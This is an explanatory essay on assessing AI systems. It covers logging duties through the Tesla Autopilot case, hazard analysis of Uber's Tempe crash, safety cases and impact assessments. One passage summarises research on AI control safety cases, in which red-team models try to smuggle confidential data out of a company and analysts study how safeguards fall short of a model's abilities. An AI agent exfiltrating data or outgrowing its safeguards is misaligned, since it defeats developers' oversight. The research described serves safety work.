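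Recording has to be built into an AI system before any harm occurs. At that point there is no victim to ask for it, and the provider may prefer not to create evidence that could later help someone sue. Remedies for harm from AI systems therefore depend largely on requiring providers to keep records from the start.

A missing log tends to be discovered only when someone needs it. An assessor can find the gap before release by choosing ten outputs from a trial run and asking the provider to reconstruct them. This does not prove that an assessor must approve every system before release, since a legislature could instead require logs and fine providers who don't have them.

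### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, tests the argument. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S when the car hit a parked vehicle and struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee later said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

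According to Electrek (2025), the car combined sensor video, internal network messages, event recorder data and other streams into one file and sent it to Tesla within about three minutes. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes as standard practice for Teslas.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it could not find the file, known as a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the search. Tesla normally indexes snapshots by the identity of the car's Autopilot computer and by trip. It found neither identifier in this case and concluded that the car had never sent the file, but the file had been on Tesla's servers all along.

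The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers and released them in August 2024. That October, a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the snapshot, and confirmation that Tesla had received it, in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy deliberately. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She called the failure to produce it negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data, three months before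 trial.

At the trial, both sides relied on a video that the hacker had made from the snapshot. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path through the parked truck. The plaintiffs argued that this showed the car had failed to warn its driver. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The record established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

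In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

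The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by accelerating, that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash, and that the punitive damages are unlawful. Even if the appeals court accepts all of this, the findings about the missing data will stand, because neither of the two issues in the brief concerns them.

The case only partly supports the argument. Nobody could have created the snapshot in 2024 if the car had not saved it in 2019. But missing records can weaken a claim without destroying it, and the plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. They had McGee's own account, and Tesla had found forward-facing video and some diagnostic data.

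A duty to record would not have solved the problem here either, because Tesla's cars already recorded and sent the data. The plaintiffs needed Tesla to be able to find the file and a way to get a copy without relying on Tesla's search. They could get their own copy only because the police had kept the damaged computers for five years. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

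How long a company must keep data matters too. The Benavides family sued Tesla almost exactly two years after the crash. The AI Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle laws, but a six-month minimum retention period like the one in Article 19 would have run out a year and a half before the suit began.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of conflict between two ethical aims, because the logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A CV-screening system's logs can reveal who is looking for a new job, and a face recognition log may contain the faces of people who did nothing wrong.

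EU law protects privacy in new cars by barring their event recorders from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner. Crash investigators don't need that information because they have the car itself. An anonymous log wouldn't help a rejected applicant, though, because nobody could find the right entry. For decisions about individuals, it is better to limit who can open the logs and to delete them once the time for complaints has passed.

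The cost of storage depends mostly on the input. If the CV sifter handles 100,000 applications a year and keeps about 200 kilobytes for each, a year's records take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A car with eight cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video a second, would fill nearly as much in one hour. That volume is a good reason to save video only around an incident, but the choice of trigger then matters a great deal. If the recorder is triggered only by collisions, there will be no record of the mistake when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and narrowly misses her.

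Trade secrets can justify restricting who sees the records, but they don't excuse a provider from keeping them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential what they learn from providers, so an assessor can inspect a file that competitors never see. Information is harder to get from one company to another, for instance from the maker of a language model to the provider of a recruitment system built on it. The July 2026 amendment requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give.

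The amendment also applies when someone turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then hand over documentation and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough.

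## Safety as the control of hazards

Safety engineers try to work out how a system could cause harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property or the environment, so that they can change the design before it does. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. The plant's engineers can control the release, but whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which they can't control.

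Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the electrical standards body IEC, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Acceptable risk is the amount that someone with the authority to decide is willing to leave in place. The standards bodies ISO/IEC once defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Under that definition, calling a system safe requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

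### Safety and reliability

A reliable system does what its specification says, every time. A car that never starts is unreliable but endangers nobody. A system can also be reliable but unsafe, which is more worrying, and Leveson and Thomas give several examples. In one, every part of a navy aircraft worked as its designers intended, but it fired a live missile at another aircraft during a planned test. The pilot had aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, but an antenna was in the way. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted a better-placed missile in such cases, and the one it chose was live.

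Accidents like this come from the way parts interact, so testing each part alone cannot reveal them. The same applies to AI models. Software that misses one person in a hundred does no harm if a shop uses it to count visitors. In a car it could kill, and the danger depends on the car's speed, its other braking systems and whether a person is watching the road. An assessor can measure a model's error rate, but can judge safety only for a whole system in a particular setting.

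### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

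| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
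| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then fell back on default predictions for each type of object, which were that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane and unknown objects stay put. It had no such default for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. It could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

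With 1.2 seconds left before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such moments, because a false alarm could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software could check the danger or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit. In that case, the software was designed to alert the operator and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. The driving system reported no fault in any sensor or program during the trip.

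### A hazard analysis, step by step

Leveson and Thomas's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, has four steps. Uber's car shows how they work.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, mainly death or injury to people inside or outside the car. They then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the car failing to keep a safe distance from a person. They restate each hazard as a constraint, which is a condition that the design must satisfy. In this example, the car must keep a safe distance from people wherever they are on the road. If the car does get too close, a second constraint requires the system to detect this and limit the injury. Uber's design broke the second constraint because it ruled out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

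The next step is to map who or what controls what. Uber's software controlled the brakes and steering, and received data about the road from sensors. The operator supervised the software, Uber's managers supervised the operator, and the state of Arizona supervised Uber.

In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it or mistime it. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is unsafe, and so is braking late. Hard braking on an empty road can also be unsafe, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the investigators do not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

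The last step is to find out what could cause each unsafe action. For late braking, possible causes include the discarded positions, the missing default for pedestrians, the one-second pause and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brakes in automated mode. Uber did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the car had no rule for conflicting brake commands. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, these brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

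Each of these choices had a reason, and each depended on the operator catching what the software missed. Months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The investigators found that Uber had not taken this seriously enough and had not regularly checked its operators' conduct, although every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

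Before the crash, Uber already had the most important fact for such an analysis, which was that people cross the road away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect this, and operators told the investigators that they saw it routinely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had no formal safety plan and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

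Nine months later it resumed testing with two operators per car, Volvo's automatic braking switched on and no delay before emergency braking. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

STPA may still miss some accident scenarios. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, but Leveson developed the method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to AI systems but acknowledges that no form of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

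### How much risk may remain

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. They must repeat this risk management process throughout the system's life, using what they learn from monitoring it. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for whatever it cannot remove, and inform and where necessary train deployers. It therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a redesign is feasible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, likewise describes redesign that eliminates a hazard as the gold standard in Leveson's approach.

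Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Teichmann gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic system's suggestions. The inattention of Uber's operator is a similar case.

Once the measures are in place, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Teichmann reads this as the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Suppose a hospital triage system misses 5 emergencies in 10,000, and its provider could cut this to 4 by tripling the running costs. Under ALARP, the provider may be able to stop at 5 if it can show that the extra cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A risk that was acceptable stops being acceptable when a cheaper way to reduce it becomes available.

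The wording of Article 9 gives some support to a stricter reading, because "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost, and a measure that triples running costs can still be technically feasible. ALARP is also a plausible test for physical injury but a poor one for violations of rights. Engineers have long weighed the price of a guard rail against the injuries it prevents, but an employer cannot defend unlawful discrimination by saying that fairness was expensive. Teichmann accepts that any systematic discrimination remaining after mitigation would probably be unacceptable. Until courts or standards settle the question, the provider makes the first judgement about its own product.

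### From severity to evidence

Engineering standards require manufacturers to produce more evidence for systems whose failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest allows less than one per 100 million hours. Few companies could run a system long enough to demonstrate the highest level, so the standard also prescribes stricter methods of design, review and testing at each higher level.

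ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D. A failure to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic would get the worst rating on all three, which makes it level D. If any one rating were a step lower, the level would be C. At level D, the standard strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome by itself.

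Such a test reveals little about a neural network. The program that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so testers can cover all of it with a handful of images. But what the network recognises depends on millions of numbers set during training. The standard also relies on engineers being able to write down what each component must do and trace an error to the line that caused it. Nobody can write down every way a pedestrian might look, so the training data partly take the place of a specification.

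ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, and Uber's driving system had none. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, does mention problems with these networks, including vulnerability to attack, and requires rigorous justification for every safety claim.

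The most specific guidance on AI in vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers topics including the safety analysis of datasets and monitoring on the road. Its introduction says that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so each manufacturer has to build a safety argument for its own project. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

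*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds a gap in ISO/PAS 8800. The standard assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the AI component. For example, a limit on deaths per billion kilometres would have to become a limit on how many pedestrians the camera software may miss. That conversion depends on how often people step into the road, how long they stay in view and what the other sensors and brakes can do. The paper argues that existing standards do not supply this conversion for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

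### The safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for the kind of argument known as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides its main claim into subclaims, each with its evidence and the assumptions on which that evidence depends.

According to the investigators' report, Uber limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, when it resumed testing. In this example, the main claim might be that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on that loop at those speeds.

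| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software brakes for people wherever they cross | In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact | Real sensors perform as well as simulated ones |
| If the software fails, the Volvo brakes stop the car | In European tests, another Volvo with the same generation of brakes avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 miles per hour | Uber's radars no longer interfere with Volvo's |
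| If both fail, an operator steps in | A camera system sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds | An attentive operator reacts in time |

The table makes the argument's weak points easy to see. One simulated crash is weak evidence for a claim about everyone who might cross the road, so an assessor would ask for many more scenarios. The argument also assumes that the three layers do not fail together, which the table leaves out. Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in 100, the Volvo brakes fail in one of 20 such cases and the operator fails in one of five. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail for one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the software's misses happen mostly on dark, wet nights, when the brakes and the operator each fail half the time, the figure is about one in 400.

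### Safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers have begun to write such arguments for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company will not smuggle out confidential data. The main evidence is an exercise in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, builds models that try to do this in a copy of the working environment. The argument depends on two assumptions that are hard to check: that the red team's models are as good at smuggling out data as a real rogue agent could be, and that the safeguards work as well in use as in the exercise.

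*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied Leveson and Thomas's method to the same scenario. The analysis listed unsafe control actions and traced some of them to their causes, including causes that a less structured analysis could miss. This suggests that STPA is useful for checking a safety case, but a study of a hypothetical system cannot show whether the extra causes would matter in practice.

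*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a hazard that may arise with any advanced model, a mismatch between its safeguards and what it can do. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must always be at least strong enough for the model's real abilities and degree of independence. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or restrict the model. This constraint is easier to write than to enforce, because developers cannot measure what a model can do as dependably as a car's designers can measure its speed and braking distance. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats it as an open question whether Leveson's approach will prove as useful for AI as it has elsewhere.

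### Who tries to break the argument

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson made this point in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work on the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that this work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. A hazard analysis is less exposed to this bias because analysts start from the accident and look for what could cause it.

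Defenders of safety cases reply that someone other than the author should challenge the argument before anyone relies on it. Authors can start this work themselves with Assurance 2.0, a method in which they write down possible objections to their own case and answer them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on this method. But an author who shares the company's blind spots will miss the same objections as everyone else there, so an outsider has to look too. The STPA study of the control safety case is an example of such a challenge, and it was easy to do because Korbak and colleagues had published their argument in full. For a real product, the outsider needs access to the evidence and enough authority that the company cannot simply ignore the findings.

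Uber faced no such reviewer in Arizona. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person on board, and it had no process for examining their safety plans. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit.

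## Ethical impact on the people affected

Assessors of ethical impact start with whether a system's purpose is legitimate, since greater accuracy only makes a bad purpose easier to achieve. If a city installed cameras that recognised every face at a protest in any weather, logged each match and never injured anyone, the system would be robust, traceable and safe, but it could still frighten people out of protesting. Assessors then look at who suffers when the system is wrong, and whether those people can find out, object and reach someone with the power to change the decision. A system can also harm people without making errors. A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to time every toilet break loses some dignity even if the timings are exact.

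### One error rate, two groups

Suppose a benefits office uses software to choose which applications to investigate for fraud. Of 10,000 honest applicants, it flags 500, an error rate of 5%.

| Honest applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Born abroad | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

An honest applicant born abroad is nearly eight times as likely to face an investigation as one born in the country. This difference is not visible in the overall rate because nine in ten applicants were born in the country. Software that flagged 5% of each group would have the same overall rate.

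Splitting the results by group exposes the gap, but people can still disagree about what equal treatment requires. Suppose another system wrongly flags 5% of honest people and catches 80% of fraudsters among both employees and the self-employed. If 10% of employees and 20% of the self-employed commit fraud, then 36% of flagged employees are innocent, compared with 20% of flagged self-employed people. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise both the risk to honest people and the reliability of a flag, so someone has to choose between them and defend the choice.

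### The assessment in order

Reisman and colleagues proposed the algorithmic impact assessment in 2018. They modelled it on environmental assessment, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The steps can be illustrated with a hypothetical case from *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025), in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs wants to offer veterans a chatbot while they wait for a mental health appointment.

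The assessors first describe what the chatbot is for, the alternatives (such as hiring more counsellors) and how the department could stop using it later. Katzman and colleagues point out that managers could cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut in-person care, a danger the assessors will miss if they describe only the app.

Next the assessors identify the people affected, including veterans who use the chatbot, veterans who would rather see a person, and counsellors. Some groups, such as transgender veterans, need separate attention because the chatbot may serve them badly. The assessors then consult these people while the design can still change. Veterans may have strong views, for example, on whether the chatbot should contact the police in a crisis.

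The next step is to rate how severe and how likely each harm is. A common method scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A very unlikely death then scores 5 × 1 = 5, lower than a frequent minor annoyance at 2 × 4 = 8. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act treats some impacts on rights as unacceptable whatever their probability, and suggests judging severity before likelihood.

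The assessors then choose measures, such as a quick route to a human counsellor and a written commitment to keep in-person services. Finally, someone decides whether to proceed, though this decision is a formality if the department has already announced a launch date. Katzman and colleagues recommend that developers consider abandoning a system if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

Nobody can foresee every effect, so the assessors should repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes. Katzman and colleagues advise against judging an assessment by how many of its predictions come true, because a predicted harm won't occur if the team prevents it.

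### Five instruments

Canada requires a scored assessment for automated decisions by federal departments, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers. The other three instruments are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted HUDERIA in 2024 to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard, guides organisations through assessing their own systems.

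| Instrument | Who fills it in | Who reads it | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department that will use the system | The public | Yes, at the two highest levels, if the approving authority refuses |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | The market surveillance authority | No, it has no approval step |
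| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | The public body buying the system | The buyer and, where appropriate, the public | Only if the buyer or national law makes it a condition |
| HUDERIA | A public authority or company | Depends on national rules | Only if national law gives it that effect |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation that develops or uses the system | Its managers and anyone they choose | Only if the managers decide to stop |

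The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments complete at the start of design and again before launch. It has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels.

A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which makes it Level III, or "high impact". If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score, which lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, and makes the system Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needs a human to make the final decision and the head of the department to approve its use, but a Level II system needs neither. Good answers about mitigation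 can therefore remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision, which is one of the most important safeguards.

Another weakness of the scoring is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk. Questions about data carry 55 of the 169 points, and a department that bought its system from a supplier may know little about the data.

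Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to describe how they will use an AI system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those groups. They must also describe the human oversight and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment has no score. A city council that uses AI to screen CVs has to complete one, but most private employers using the same software do not.

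Scholars disagree about how much the article will achieve. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the assessment as a substantive legal and ethical process rather than a checklist. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) objects that deployers assess risks of harm, and so deal with rights only indirectly. This objection is persuasive for the protest cameras, which injure freedom of assembly even though no individual may be able to point to a harm. The article also does not explicitly require deployers to consider alternatives to the system. The duty does not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how deployers carry it out.

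### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax administration began scoring childcare benefit applications with a risk model that learned from past cases. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model gave them no reasons for its scores. When officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros.

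The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

An assessment in 2013 could have revealed the missing reasons and the use of nationality, which would have appeared in any list of the model's inputs. Canada's questionnaire now covers both points. Checking whether the model wrongly flagged foreign parents more often would have been harder, since officials would have needed past applications with reliable findings about who had cheated. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors usually need data on outcomes more than access to a model's internals, and says that nobody collects such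 data.

The assessment would probably have missed the ruinous repayments. They came from the tax administration's strict reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. Assessors who looked only at the model would have rated a false flag as a minor nuisance, an extra check by an official. They would have had to follow a flagged family's case through to the repayment demand to see how severe the consequences could be.

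Even a correct warning might not have helped. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits service, wrote that the service had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the same investigation that August, but parents still waited years for compensation.

### New York City's bias audit law

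Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a bias audit. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that the audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

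*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although it does not prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

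For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top scorers, who include 8% of the men and 3% of the women, the ratio at that cut-off is below 0.4.

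Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

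The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers may have been selective about which audits they published. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer could have a sensible legal reason not to post an audit, since a poor ratio is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

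Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Missing data can change the ratios substantially. If the earlier example had another 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women, the women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if none of them advanced and rise to 1.4 if all did. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

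The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

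This evidence shows that employers could ignore the duty at little risk, but not whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use such tools or how biased the unpublished ones are. The risk may now be growing, since the agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also describes a new commissioner with more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates but not to commission bias audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues.

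### Paperwork, and what might prevent it

The New York audits with invented data support a wider complaint that organisations fill in assessments just to have them on file. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge the danger of a "tick-box" approach, in which people believe that a completed checklist makes a system ethical. They reply that a checklist can start a discussion, and they have trainees debate which problems are serious. This works in training, but a manager with a deadline can skip the debate.

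*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar complaint about a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found that the assessment gave yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes were very high, but included little about why the tool might cause harm. Katzman and colleagues see some value even in a superficial assessment, because it leaves a record of what the developers considered. If harm follows, a court or regulator can use the record to judge whether the developers should have foreseen it.

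Publishing the answers lets outsiders check them, but New York's experience shows that it also gives organisations a reason to hide bad results. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing an audit, but the agency would also need the power to inspect hiring tools to catch employers that never commission one.

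Outside review makes it harder for an organisation to overlook its own mistakes. Canadian systems at Level II and above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and departments must publish the review or a summary before launch. But the department chooses the reviewer, who may be a contractor hoping for more work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities should get enough information to test the safeguards themselves.

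A reviewer's findings can still be ignored, as Palmen's memo was, unless someone has the power to refuse the system. In Canada, the head of the department has that power at Level III, but may also be the person who wants the system. At Level IV the decision moves to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers outside the department. Whoever decides also needs a standard for refusing, and New York's auditors have neither that standard nor the power to refuse.

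## The timing problem in controlling technology

An official who can refuse a system must also decide when to do so. Before release, there is little evidence of how the system will affect people. Evidence builds up after release, but more people also come to rely on the system. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma.

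People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that both conditions rarely hold at once:

- Early on, when a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee its social effects well enough to justify controlling it.
- Later, when the effects are apparent, the technology is entrenched. Other things have come to depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

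### How the motor car became hard to change

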